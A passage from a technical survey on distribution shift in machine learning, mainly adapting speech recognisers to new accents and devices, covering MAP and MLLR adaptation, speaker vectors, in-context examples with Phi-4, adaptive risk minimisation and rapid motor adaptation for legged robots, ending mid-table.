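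A learned estimator has its own training distribution, so a new domain can make both the estimator and the recogniser less accurate. Jia and Van hamme's add-on for correcting word confidences helped little on the volunteers' recordings when they had trained it only on audiobooks. An unfamiliar accent could cause the same problem. An estimator trained on American speakers may have learned to associate low confidence with errors, but a recogniser can transcribe a New Zealander's vowels incorrectly and still produce fluent English with high confidence.

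Recognisers have only partly met the 2016 call for calibrated results on unfamiliar speech. Whisper stayed calibrated in moderate noise but not in heavy noise, and the audiobook recogniser needed labels from the new recordings. Neither experiment tested unfamiliar accents separately, although they were half of the original proposal. The broader aim of estimating performance on any new distribution cannot be met without further assumptions, as the "pen" and "pin" example shows.

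### Uncertainty that widens with distance

All the methods so far leave the model's predictions unchanged and estimate its errors separately. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead changes the predictions, making them less certain when an input is unfamiliar and the training data did not establish what to predict for it.

Their motivation is again that the size of a shift doesn't determine how many errors it causes. Suppose a model has one feature and has to learn the value at which the answer changes from no to yes. If all the training examples lie close to that value, the model can do well on the whole range, including very distant inputs. If they lie only at the two extremes, they don't show where the answer changes, so the model may fail on inputs in the middle.

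A Bayesian model considers many settings of its parameters θ instead of one. It starts with a prior, which is a weight for each setting, and multiplies each weight by how well that setting explains the labelled data. The result is the posterior, and the model's prediction is the average over the settings, weighted by the posterior. In an ordinary Bayesian model, a new input x\* has no effect on these weights. Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on it. For a yes-or-no question, their prior gives each setting a weight proportional to

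q(1 − q) · Πᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of "yes" that the setting gives to training input i, and q is the one it gives to the new input. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when q = 0.5, so the prior favours settings that are undecided about the new input.

Suppose a model predicts whether a transcript is right, and its only feature, x, is 1 in a quiet room and −1 in a café. The model puts β₀ + β₁x through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. All the training recordings come from quiet rooms, where the settings (β₀, β₁) = (2, 0) and (1, 1) both give 88%, so both fit the training data equally well. In the café, the first setting still gives 88%, but the second gives 50%.

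An ordinary model that weights the two settings equally predicts 69% for the café. The new factor is 0.105 for the first setting and 0.25 for the second, which lowers the prediction to 61%. For another quiet recording, the factor is the same for both settings, so the prediction stays at 88%. The extra uncertainty therefore appears only where the training data don't determine the answer.

Calculating the exact posterior for every new input would take too long, so a neural network learns to approximate it. The network takes the new input's features and a summary of the training inputs, and outputs a mean and a variance for each parameter in the model's last layer. The system then draws several sets of parameter values from this distribution and combines their predictions.

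Training this network requires examples of shifts, but the engineer has only the original data. Slavutsky and Blei therefore draw many small random samples from it, with 10 to 50 test inputs each. By chance, some samples have an unusual mix of inputs, and these stand in for future shifts. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the deployment data, if the training data include every kind of input that appears in deployment. The training also penalises large differences in performance between samples.

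It can take an enormous number of random samples to get one as shifted as the deployment data. If 1% of the training clips are noisy and half of the deployment clips will be, a random sample of 20 training clips has at least ten noisy ones about once in 600 trillion draws. The experiments used 10 to 30 samples at each training step, so the method probably works by learning from mild shifts and extrapolating to stronger ones.

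In one synthetic test, the training data left out the middle of the range, where the answer changes. The new method and the best of three distance-based competitors both had 90.0% accuracy, but the new method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the competitor. In another test, the models trained on the lower half of a range and predicted values across all of it. The new method's typical prediction error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best competitor, and only the new method captured how the random variation in the values grew along the range.

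The researchers also ran six tests on photographs and three on tables of house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Their method had the best average result in all nine. In the tests with blurred or low-contrast photographs, 10% of the training images had the same damage as 90% of the test images, so the training data already included a little of the shift. The tests on real data measured accuracy and prediction error instead of calibration. They show that the method can improve predictions under a change of mix, but the direct evidence for better uncertainty estimates comes from the synthetic tests.

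### A changed population or a broken pipeline

Even an accurate warning about errors doesn't reveal their cause. In the streaming example, subscribers might start listening to less music, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a failed lookup might replace their listening counts with zeros while they listen as much as before. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but the company should consider retraining the model in the first and repair the lookup in the second. Leest and colleagues wanted to tell these causes apart before the true outcomes arrived 37 days later.

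They first tested importance weighting and an estimator that uses optimal transport to match current users with past users and assigns them the past users' outcomes. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing users the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Simulated change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
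|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening counts lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works for one cause, but for the other it does worse than assuming no change. When both causes are present, neither estimator does better than assuming no change.

Counterfactual model testing recreates both causes on old data with known outcomes. Suppose the age field is missing for 60% of current users. The engineer deletes the age of a random 60% of past users and fills the gaps with the live system's default value. The engineer then reweights the past users to match the current ones, using only features that the fault didn't affect, such as country. The model's performance on this altered data is an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test without the deletions shows how much a repair would help.

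For missing-data faults in the streaming data, this method misjudged the F1 score by 6.8 points out of 100 on average. Importance weighting was off by 9.9 points, optimal transport by 15.7, and assuming no change by 11.2. But for missing-data faults in a loan dataset, assuming no change was more accurate than the new method, with an average F1 error of 2.9 points against 3.4.

The simulation of the streaming service also shows why the size of a fault is a poor guide to repairs. In the ninth week, correcting a change of monetary units would have helped far more than any other repair. The full method identified this, but a version that ignored the change in the mix of users predicted that the repair would do slight harm. The full method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, which was unrelated to the simulated faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of users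 who left. The researchers didn't establish the cause. In most of their experiments, they also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which may not happen in real monitoring.

A café chain could apply the same idea to speech. If a damaged microphone loses the high frequencies, the chain can filter them out of its transcribed reference recordings, run the recogniser on the results, and measure the new WER directly. It can't do this as easily for a new accent, because no simple filter turns a Texan accent into a Glaswegian one.

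## Adapting to speakers and accents through a latent variable

Every Glaswegian customer supplies a sample of a Glaswegian accent just by ordering. A recogniser can use a customer's first few words to infer how they speak, and then use that to transcribe the rest. Researchers describe this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity z such as the speaker's accent:

p(words | audio) = Σ_z p(words | audio, z) · p(z | audio)

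The recogniser computes the probability of each transcript under each possible accent, then averages these probabilities across accents, weighting each accent by its probability given the audio.

Suppose 10% of the callers to a phone line are New Zealanders and the rest are Americans. A caller says a word that sounds like "pin". There is a 5% chance that the word was "pen" if the caller is American, and an 80% chance if the caller is a New Zealander. The overall probability of "pen" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%. The caller then pronounces "fish" like "fush". Suppose New Zealanders do this 60% of the time and Americans 1%. The probability that the caller is a New Zealander rises from 10% to 87%, and the probability of "pen" rises to 70%.

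The second word changed the transcript of the first, although nobody measured how far the caller was from the training data. This adaptation works only if one of the possible values of z is close to the caller's accent. Here z can only be American or New Zealand, and neither would fit a caller from Glasgow.

### MAP adaptation

Bell, Fainberg and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition*, trace speaker adaptation back to the 1960s. The recognisers of the 1990s described each speech sound with bell curves over acoustic features, and the centre μ₀ of each curve was an average over all the training speakers. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation, which Gauvain and Lee introduced in that decade, moves each centre towards the new speaker:

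μ = (τμ₀ + Σₜ γₜxₜ) / (τ + Σₜ γₜ)

Here xₜ is the short frame of audio at time t, and γₜ is the probability that the frame belongs to this curve. The constant τ acts like a number of imaginary frames at the old centre. Write n for the sum of the γₜ, which is the number of frames heard of this sound, and x̄ for their average. Subtracting μ₀ from both sides gives

μ − μ₀ = n / (n + τ) · (x̄ − μ₀)

After n frames, the centre has therefore moved a fraction n / (n + τ) of the distance to the speaker. With τ = 10 and a speaker 2 units away, five frames move it 5/15 × 2 = 0.67 units, and fifty frames move it 50/60 × 2 = 1.67 units.

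| Frames heard | Share of the distance covered | Error left, speaker 1 unit away | Error left, 2 units away | Error left, 4 units away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

This is the simplest form of adaptation in proportion to the degree of a shift. The correction grows with the speaker's distance and the amount of evidence, and the same calculation both measures the shift and corrects for it. But the remaining error is τ / (n + τ) times the distance, so for a given number of frames it is also largest for the most distant speakers. To reduce the error to 0.2, the recogniser needs 40 frames from a speaker 1 unit away, 90 from a speaker 2 units away and 190 from a speaker 4 units away.

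The best τ depends on how much speakers differ from one another. If the frames vary around a speaker's own centre with variance s², and speakers' centres vary around μ₀ with variance s₀², the expected squared error is smallest when τ = s² / s₀². A τ of 10 is therefore best when s² is ten times s₀². If the customer instead belongs to a more varied group, such as learners of English from many countries, whose centres are spread twice as widely, then s₀² is four times as large, the best τ is 2.5, and five frames should move the centre 67% of the way instead of 33%. A rough advance estimate of the size of the shift is useful because it determines how much weight to give the first few frames. In practice, engineers usually set τ to one constant by trial and error, as Bell and colleagues note, although Gauvain and Lee discussed estimating it from data.

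MAP's main weakness is that it adapts each centre separately. A customer who asks for a flat white provides frames of "f" and "l" but none of "sh", so the centre for "sh" stays at the training average. A recogniser of this kind can have thousands of curves, so moving most of them takes a lot of speech.

### Sharing evidence between sounds

Other methods need less speech because they estimate fewer numbers. Vocal tract length normalisation estimates only one. A vocal tract that is 10% shorter raises all the resonances of a voice by about 11%, so the method stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to compensate. A few words are enough to estimate this number, but it can't describe an accent that raises the resonances of some vowels and lowers those of others.

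Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), from the mid-1990s, gives many curves the same linear transform:

μ = Aμ₀ + b

The method chooses the matrix A and the offset b that make the new speaker's audio most probable. With 39 features per frame, a common choice at the time, A and b together contain 1,560 numbers, whereas MAP would have 195,000 coordinates to move in a recogniser with 5,000 curves.

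A shared transform needs less speech because it assumes that a speaker's sounds shift together. Suppose the customer has supplied 50 frames of "a", centred 2 units above the training average, and none of "e". MAP moves "a" by 1.67 units and leaves "e" alone. The simplest transform, a single shared offset, moves both by 2. This corrects "e" if the customer's "e" is also 2 units high, but introduces a 2-unit error if the customer pronounces "e" like everyone else. Engineers manage this risk by varying how many curves share a transform. Each basic sound can have its own transform when there is plenty of speech, but when there is very little, there may be only two, one for speech and one for everything else.

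A variant called constrained or feature-space MLLR (fMLLR) uses the same matrix for both the centres and the spreads of the curves. This is mathematically equivalent to leaving the recogniser unchanged and transforming the incoming audio features. The method has stayed in use longer than the recognisers it was built for because engineers can also feed the transformed features to a neural network.

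The eigenvoice method further restricts how the model lets speakers differ. It builds a separate model for each training speaker, joins all of that model's centres into one long vector, and finds the few directions in which these vectors vary most. It represents a new speaker as the average vector plus a weighted sum of those directions, and the weights are the latent variable z. Because there are only a few weights, they can be estimated from a little speech. If training speakers who raised one vowel usually raised another as well, hearing a new speaker raise the first is evidence that they also raise the second.

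The disadvantage is that some errors never go away. A speaker might be 5 units from the average, 3 along the known directions and 4 at right angles to them. With eigenvoices, the model stays at least 4 units from the speaker however long they talk, while MAP would eventually reach the speaker's position. For this method, the direction of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. A speaker far from the average in a familiar direction is easier to adapt to than a nearer one in a direction in which the training speakers didn't vary.

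All of these methods have to assign frames to sounds. This is easiest with a transcript, so early dictation programs had new users read a known passage aloud. Without a transcript, the recogniser can transcribe the speech, adapt to its own output, and transcribe the speech again. Bell and colleagues cite some evidence that the quality of the first transcript matters little for methods with few adjustable numbers, provided that the unadapted version of the same model produced it. A transform shared by thousands of curves is too rigid to fit individual mistakes in the transcript.

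### Speaker vectors and neural networks

An i-vector (short for identity vector) applies the idea behind eigenvoices without depending on the recogniser. A set of bell curves describes speech in general, and the centres for speaker s are

m_s = m + Tλ

where m holds the general centres, T is a matrix of directions shared by all speakers, and λ is the i-vector, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. Calculating it requires no transcript, because the general curves aren't tied to particular words. Engineers append the i-vector to every frame of audio and train the recogniser on many speakers, so that it learns how to use the extra information.

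The algebra of the first layer shows what the i-vector does. If U holds the weights on the audio features x, V the weights on the i-vector and b the offsets, the layer calculates

Ux + Vλ + b

For any one speaker, Vλ is constant, so the i-vector only changes the offsets. A speaker twice as far from the average in the same direction gets twice the change. Later layers may not preserve this proportion, and no training examples show how they should respond to a speaker far outside the training range.

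The x-vector, a newer alternative, comes from a neural network trained to tell speakers apart. Engineers rarely use x-vectors to adapt recognisers, because experiments haven't shown consistent improvements in accuracy. Bell and colleagues suggest that the training task is part of the reason. A person should get the same x-vector over a phone line as over a studio microphone, so the network learns to discard information about the recording channel that a recogniser may benefit from. A variant called the r-vector comes from a network trained to predict the acoustics of the room.

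Learning hidden unit contributions (LHUC) adapts the recogniser's own network. It multiplies the output h of each hidden unit by a factor specific to the speaker:

h′ = r ⊙ h

The symbol ⊙ means that each unit has its own factor. A layer of 1,000 units needs 1,000 factors, while a full matrix would need a million numbers. The engineer finds the factors by gradient descent on the speaker's own speech, using a correct transcript or the recogniser's first attempt at one. One variant calculates the factors from the i-vector and uses 94% less memory than ordinary LHUC.

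A network can still overfit to a few sentences, so most methods include something that keeps it close to the original. Huang and colleagues did this by bringing MAP to neural networks. They adapted a network to each training speaker in turn, recorded the mean μ and covariance Σ of the adapted parameters, and then penalised a new speaker's parameters θ by

½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)

This penalty is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average speaker. It dominates when there is little speech, keeping the parameters near the average, until enough speech accumulates for the recordings to outweigh it. As in the earlier table, unusual speakers end up furthest from the settings they need.

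### Accent labels and codebooks

A café customer may say only one sentence, but if the recogniser can identify their accent, it can use what it has learned from other speakers who share it. Yoo, Song and Bengio (2022), in *A Highly Adaptive Acoustic Model for Accurate Multi-Dialect Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 960 hours of native English speech and 46 to 131 hours each from Chinese, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese speakers. They left Korean speakers out of the training data to test the recogniser on an unfamiliar accent.

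Their network scales and shifts the features x in each layer:

x′ = γ ⊙ x + β

A small extra network calculates γ and β from a label for the speaker's accent and a summary of the utterance, which is the previous layer's output averaged over all frames. The summary can itself carry information about the accent. When the network received only the summary, the values of γ and β still clustered by accent, especially in the higher layers.

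| Recogniser, WER % | Native | Chinese | All seven trained groups | Korean, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no accent information | 5.93 | 29.40 | 15.87 | 30.30 |
| A separate model for each accent | 5.79 | 28.32 | 15.12 | 33.20 |
| Adapted using the summary | 5.92 | 27.27 | 15.05 | 29.22 |
| Adapted using label and summary | 5.87 | 26.14 | 14.44 | 37.96 |
| Label and summary, with an "unknown" label | 5.80 | 26.61 | 14.51 | 28.51 |

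No label existed for the speakers in the Korean column, so Yoo and colleagues first labelled them as native. This raised their WER from 30% to 38%, so a wrong value of z did more harm than having no z. In the final version, they labelled a random tenth of the training utterances "unknown", so the network also learned to work from the audio alone. Using that label for the Korean speakers lowered their WER to 28.5%.

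With the Korean speakers included, the final version made 8.1% fewer errors than the model without accent information. The reduction was about 2% for native speakers, between 6% and 13% for the six trained accents, and 6% for Korean. Adaptation helped foreign accents more than native speech, but the improvement wasn't largest for Korean, which had the least training data.

A recogniser with a codebook keeps a fixed set of vectors from known speakers and describes a new voice as a weighted mix of them, so it doesn't need to give the voice a single label. In two systems that Bell and colleagues describe, an attention mechanism calculates new weights for every frame, so a Glaswegian's voice might be represented mostly by one stored speaker in one vowel and mostly by another in the next. Finding these weights is easier than estimating a precise vector from a few seconds of speech. But like eigenvoices,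 a codebook can only produce mixtures of the vectors it already contains.

Two papers investigated which layers of a network matter most for accents. *Accented Speech Recognition Inspired by Human Perception* (2021) fine-tuned a 17-layer recogniser on interviews with Holocaust witnesses, most of whom had Central or Eastern European accents. Updating the whole network gave a WER of 27.4%, and updating only layers 9 to 15 gave 25.1%. The researchers tuned their settings on the same 1.5 hours of speech that they used for the results, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found accent information concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers, in their case within the model's audio encoder. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for accented and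 standard speech, and used it to adjust the activations during transcription without changing any weights. Because this difference is an average across speakers, a mild accent should need a smaller adjustment than a strong one.

Fine-tuning takes far more speech than a customer could provide. In the 2021 paper, a recogniser trained on 100 hours of mostly native speech had a WER of 47.2% on the interviews, and fine-tuning on 40 hours of transcribed interviews lowered it to 32.4%. Human listeners adapt much faster. Clarke and Garrett found in 2004 that people process foreign-accented speech more slowly at first, but that the delay shrinks within a minute.

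### How people adapt

One explanation for the speed of human adaptation is that listeners already have expectations about how speakers vary. Kleinschmidt and Jaeger proposed in 2015 that listeners recognise familiar speakers, generalise to similar ones and adapt to new ones. Hosier and Bicknell, in *Generalization in Accent Adaptation as Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, built a model of this kind for foreign accents. It tracks how often a talker makes each possible substitution, such as "z" for "th", at three levels:

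- μ, the average rate (on a logarithmic scale) across all foreign accents
- a, the rate for one accent, drawn from N(μ, σₐ²)
- t, the rate for one talker, drawn from N(a, σₜ²)

The number of times the talker makes the substitution then follows a Poisson distribution with mean eᵗ × ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of speech. Hearing a talker changes the estimate of t the most, the estimate of a less, and the estimate of μ the least.

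In a simpler version with a single pronunciation feature, the overall average, the accents and the talkers each contribute one unit of variance, and the listener can measure each talker's position exactly. If a talker is 3 units from what the listener expected, the listener should expect the same talker to be 3 units from that original expectation next time, another talker with the same accent to be 2 units away, and a talker with a different accent to be 1 unit away. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table, in which the talkers are 3 units away on average.

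| The listener has heard | Expected shift, same talker | New talker, same accent | New talker, new accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One talker | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Five talkers with one accent | – | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Five talkers with five accents | – | – | 2.1 |

Experiments by Bradlow and Bent, and later by Baese-Berk and colleagues, found the same pattern. Listeners who had practised on five Mandarin-accented talkers understood a new talker with that accent better than listeners who had practised on only one (2.7 against 2.0 in the table). Listeners who had practised on the test talker did better still (3.0). Listeners also understood a Slovakian talker better after hearing five different accents than after hearing five Mandarin-accented talkers (2.1 against 1.4).

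Hosier and Bicknell compared their hierarchical model with a flat one that treats all talkers as the same source. Both models reproduced the benefits of practising on the test talker and of hearing many accents, although the flat model reproduced the second only because the Slovakian talker's errors happened to resemble those in the five-accent set. Only the hierarchical model reproduced the advantage of hearing five Mandarin speakers rather than one, and only when it assumed that talkers with the same accent differ a lot. It was also moderately better at predicting which sentences listeners would transcribe correctly, but this advantage depended on the assumed variances. The model also assumes that listeners know who is speaking and which accent they have, whereas a recogniser usually has to infer both.

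Jin, Zhu and Jaeger, in *Latent speech representations learned through self-supervised learning predict listeners’ generalization of adaptation*, offer a simpler explanation, that listeners may just store the speech they have heard and understand a new talker to the extent that the talker sounds like something they have stored. Newer experiments have found that listeners can generalise to a new talker after hearing as few as 16 sentences from only one other talker.

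To test this, the researchers used data from 320 people who transcribed sentences spoken by a Mandarin-accented talker. Beforehand, participants had listened to that same talker, another talker with a foreign accent, five talkers with foreign accents, or five native speakers. The researchers passed the recordings through HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech, and measured the distance between the test talker's version of each word and the version by the talkers the participant had heard. Similarity fell exponentially with this distance. Similarity predicted which words participants got right, even after the researchers accounted for the kind of practice each person had.

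People who had practised on native speakers did worse than similarity alone would predict, perhaps because the switch to a foreign accent was itself disruptive. The practice sentences never contained the test words, so the analysis assumes that listeners could work out how a talker would have said them.

Both accounts predict that hearing several talkers usually helps, but for different reasons. In the hierarchical account, averaging over talkers separates the accent from each talker's quirks. In the similarity account, hearing five talkers instead of one makes it more likely that one of them resembles the next talker. If Jin and colleagues are right, a café chain's speech system could do well by finding the stored speaker most similar to the customer, without estimating an accent.

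### Examples in the prompt

Some recent models can use stored examples directly through in-context learning, in which the user puts examples in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* with Phi-4 Multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts text and audio together. They gave it up to 12 recordings (about 50 seconds of speech in total), each followed by its correct transcript, and then a new recording to transcribe.

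The 36 speakers tested came from three collections of English read aloud. CMU-Arctic has mostly American speakers, L2-Arctic has non-native speakers, and the Hispanic-English Corpus has native Spanish speakers living in the United States.

| WER % by number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-Arctic, 15 speakers | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
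| L2-Arctic, 14 speakers | 6.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Its Korean speakers | 4.2 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 4.5 | 14.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Its Mandarin speakers | 7.4 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Hispanic-English, 7 speakers | 12.7 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

Averaged over speakers, the WER fell from 6.1% without examples to 4.9% with twelve, a relative reduction of 19.7%. Most of the benefit came within the first 25 to 30 seconds of examples. Roll and colleagues compare this to human listeners, who improve quickly at first and then level off.

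One speaker accounts for more than half of the average improvement. This speaker, from the Hispanic-English Corpus, had a WER of 63.9% without examples and 41.0% with twelve. The paper points out the speaker's influence on the Hispanic-English result, where the average for the other six fell only from 4.2% to 4.0%. Across all 35 remaining speakers, the average fell from 4.4% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of 13%. Still, 31 of the 36 speakers had fewer errors with twelve examples than with none.

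The first example often raised the WER. In L2-Arctic it went from 6.5% to 10.5%, with increases in all five language groups. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first has to pick up the format of the task, because its developers hadn't trained it on prompts like these. Changing the format by putting "Transcription:" before each transcript made the results with few examples more stable and lowered the WER by up to 0.9 points in L2-Arctic. The Korean WER jumps between about 4% and 15%, which looks more like occasional failures than slow learning. A few transcripts with many inserted words could raise the average for such a small group by that much.

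Adaptation did not help Mandarin speakers, whose error rate was 7.4% before and 7.7% after. The researchers consider the difference to be within the noise, and suggest that interference between the speakers' two languages may explain weak results like this one.

If Phi-4 adapted as MAP does, speakers further from the training data would get larger corrections. This happened within CMU-Arctic, where WER fell by 1.2 points for the speakers with German and Indian accents and by 0.4 for the Americans. But the L2-Arctic speakers started with 2.6 times as many errors as the CMU-Arctic speakers, and their WER fell by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.9. After twelve examples, WER was still 10.7% for Vietnamese speakers and 1.5% for Americans. Apart from the one outlier, the evidence doesn't support the paper's claim that the method helps most with the varieties that recognisers handle worst.

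The examples could come from the target speaker or from someone else with the same accent. With one to three examples, the choice made almost no difference (5.6% against 5.7%). With four to six, the same speaker was better, at 4.5% against 5.6%. With ten to twelve, the other speaker was slightly better, at 4.3% against 4.5%. Roll and colleagues infer that the model adapts first to the individual and then to the accent. A gap in one range is weak evidence for this, especially since the L2-Arctic results were unstable in that range. The more useful finding is that a stranger's speech can work about as well as the customer's own, because a café chain can collect examples of an accent before the customer arrives.

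A follow-up suggests that some of the benefit comes from the words in the examples. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) tested six models on L2-Arctic, including Whisper and Phi-4. A single random example from a different speaker changed the WER by 0.1 points or less for five of the models. That speaker could have had any accent, so this doesn't contradict the finding that a stranger with the right accent helps. Four random examples from the same speaker lowered Whisper's WER from 7.8% to 6.7%, which must be mostly adaptation to the voice. When the four examples also had similar wording to the target, the WER fell to 6.0%. The researchers chose these examples by comparing Whisper-style first-pass transcripts, so the selection doesn't require knowing what the speaker said.

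Meng and colleagues also tried joining all the recordings together and putting the examples' transcripts after them, rather than alternating recordings and transcripts. The model then continued with the transcript of the new recording. All six models could adapt this way, including those that don't contain a large language model. With four random examples from the same speaker, Phi-4's WER was 5.7% in this format and 6.1% in the alternating one, but Qwen2.5-Omni did clearly better with alternating examples. The gains were smaller on recordings of spontaneous speech in meetings. Phi-4 failed completely on these recordings in the alternating format because it copied the examples' transcripts instead of transcribing the new recording.

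Even when these experiments used a model's first attempt to choose examples, the examples had correct transcripts. In a conversation, earlier turns can serve as the examples. *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR* (2026) tested this on Mandarin dialects and Cantonese. Before fine-tuning, giving the model the earlier turns made its Cantonese transcripts worse. After fine-tuning on such conversations, the earlier turns helped, and keeping their audio helped more than keeping only the text, with 3.74% of characters wrong instead of 4.14%. The transcripts of earlier turns were accurate in this test, but a café's recogniser would have to rely on the transcripts it produced itself. If a customer says only one sentence, there are no earlier turns, so the recogniser has to infer the accent from the sentence it is transcribing.

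## Whether accent-style adaptation works for other kinds of shift

Accents suit this kind of adaptation unusually well. The mix of accents changes from one café to the next, but for any given accent the same sounds still stand for the same words. In terms of the latent variable z, p(z) changes and p(words | audio, z) doesn't. For the method to work on some other shift, five things should be true:

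1. The variation has few dimensions, so a small sample is enough to estimate z.
2. The value of z persists over many inputs from one source, as a caller's accent does during a call.
3. The system can infer z without labels.
4. The training data covered a range of values of z that includes the new one or comes close to it.
5. Given z, the right answer to any input is the same as in training.

Only the fourth condition depends on the size of the shift, measured relative to what the training covered. A large shift that meets all five conditions can be easier to handle than a small one that fails to meet the fifth.

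### Recording devices

Changes of microphone seem easy to adapt to, because a microphone alters everything it records in much the same way, so a few numbers might describe its effect, and it doesn't change what happened in the room. *Variational Bayesian Adaptive Learning of Deep Latent Variables for Acoustic Knowledge Transfer* (Hu, Siniscalchi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks that classify a clip by its surroundings, such as a shopping mall. The training data included about 10,000 clips from one high-quality device and 750 from each of eight others, six of them simulated. One network was right 79% of the time on the original device and 38% on the others.

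Their latent variable is the list of activations in a layer near the network's output. Each clip from a new device had a twin, a recording of the same moment on the original device. For each new device, the researchers trained a separate network on the labelled clips, with a penalty for each clip of

(1 / 2σ²) · ‖μ_new − μ_original‖²

Here μ_new is the new network's list of activations for the clip, μ_original is the original network's list for the clip's twin, and σ² is a fixed variance. The penalty trains the new network to match the original network's activations despite the different microphone.

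Training from scratch on the new device's clips gave 54% accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning gave 64%, and fine-tuning with the penalty gave 70%. The researchers also tested spoken commands in four kinds of background noise, with 400 labelled recordings for each. These recordings had no twins, so the penalty used the average activations for each command in the original data. Accuracy was 93.1% with the penalty and 91.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

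The method does not meet the third condition because it needs labels from the new device. Its latent variable also describes a clip rather than a microphone, so it can't use what it learns about one new microphone to handle the next. A café chain that bought a ninth kind of microphone would have to collect and label another set of clips. The experiment shows that knowledge from one device helps on another, but not that a system can identify its device from the audio.

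### Handwriting and damaged photographs

A handwritten mark can be a "2" or an "a" depending on who wrote it. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a network to settle such cases by looking at other characters from the same writer, without being told what they are. Each training step has three parts:

1. Choose one writer and a batch of K characters by that writer.
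2. Adapt the network using only the images.
3. Measure the adapted network's errors using the labels, and change both the network and the adaptation procedure to reduce them.

In symbols, if g is the network, θ its parameters and h the adaptation procedure with parameters φ, training minimises

average over writers of (1/K) Σₖ loss(g(xₖ; θ′), yₖ), where θ′ = h(θ, x₁, …, x_K; φ)

After training, the system needs only the second part, which uses no labels. In one version, a small extra network turns each image into a vector, and z is the average of these vectors over the batch. In another, z is the mean and variance of the network's features over the batch, and the network uses them to rescale those features. The adapted network classified one writer's ambiguous "a" as a "2" when it had only two images from that writer, but classified it correctly when it had 50.

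The researchers tested the method on 35 writers whose handwritten characters were not in the training data. They also trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 56 kinds of damage, such as blurring, and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types.

| Accuracy, % | Writers, average | Worst writer | Damaged photographs, average | Worst kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 49.6 |
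| Ordinary training, feature statistics from the test batch | 81.1 | 66.9 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Average vector, trained on mixed batches | 81.5 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
| Average vector, trained on one group at a time | 85.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 67.7 |
| Feature statistics, trained on one group at a time | 85.7 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 71.1 |

The two rows for the average vector test the condition that z persists. They compare networks of the same design, one of which was trained on batches that mixed writers or kinds of damage, so a batch gave little information about any single image. On handwriting, that network did hardly better than ordinary training, and on photographs it did slightly worse. In the last row, the method raises accuracy over ordinary training by almost 10 points on the worst writer but by less than 6 on average, so it helps most where the ordinary network is weakest.

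A large batch isn't always necessary. On a harder set of damaged photographs, networks trained with batches of 50 came close to their full accuracy after 25 images, even when these arrived one at a time. The later *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2025) also trains on simulated shifts, but it trains a separate module to adjust the features for a fixed classifier.

Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which they expected adaptation to help, so their results don't show how common such problems are. They also state that the method must fail when the unlabelled inputs, however many there are, carry no information about how inputs relate to answers. The law firm that wants every "um" in its transcripts is such a case, because its recordings sound like everyone else's.

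### Legged robots

A walking robot can learn about the ground and the load it carries from its own movement. If a leg carries a heavy load, a joint moves less than the controller commanded, and the difference gives information about the load. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used such differences to adapt a 12 kg four-legged robot within a fraction of a second.

The researchers trained the system entirely in simulation, where they knew 17 numbers that affect walking: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. One network compressed these into eight numbers, the latent variable z, and a controller learned to walk by trial and error with z as an input. Those 17 numbers aren't available on a real robot, so the researchers trained another network to produce an estimate, ẑ, from the last half-second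 of the robot's movements and commands, by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖². The correct z came from the simulation, so nobody had to label data by hand.

They then tested the controllers in simulation on slightly wider ranges than in training, for example loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

| Controller | Successful runs, % |
|---|---|
| Knows the true z | 76.2 |
| Estimates z from recent movement | 73.5 |
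| One way of walking for all conditions, trained without z | 62.4 |
| Estimates the physical quantities themselves | 56.5 |
| Trained with z, but with the estimator switched off | 52.1 |
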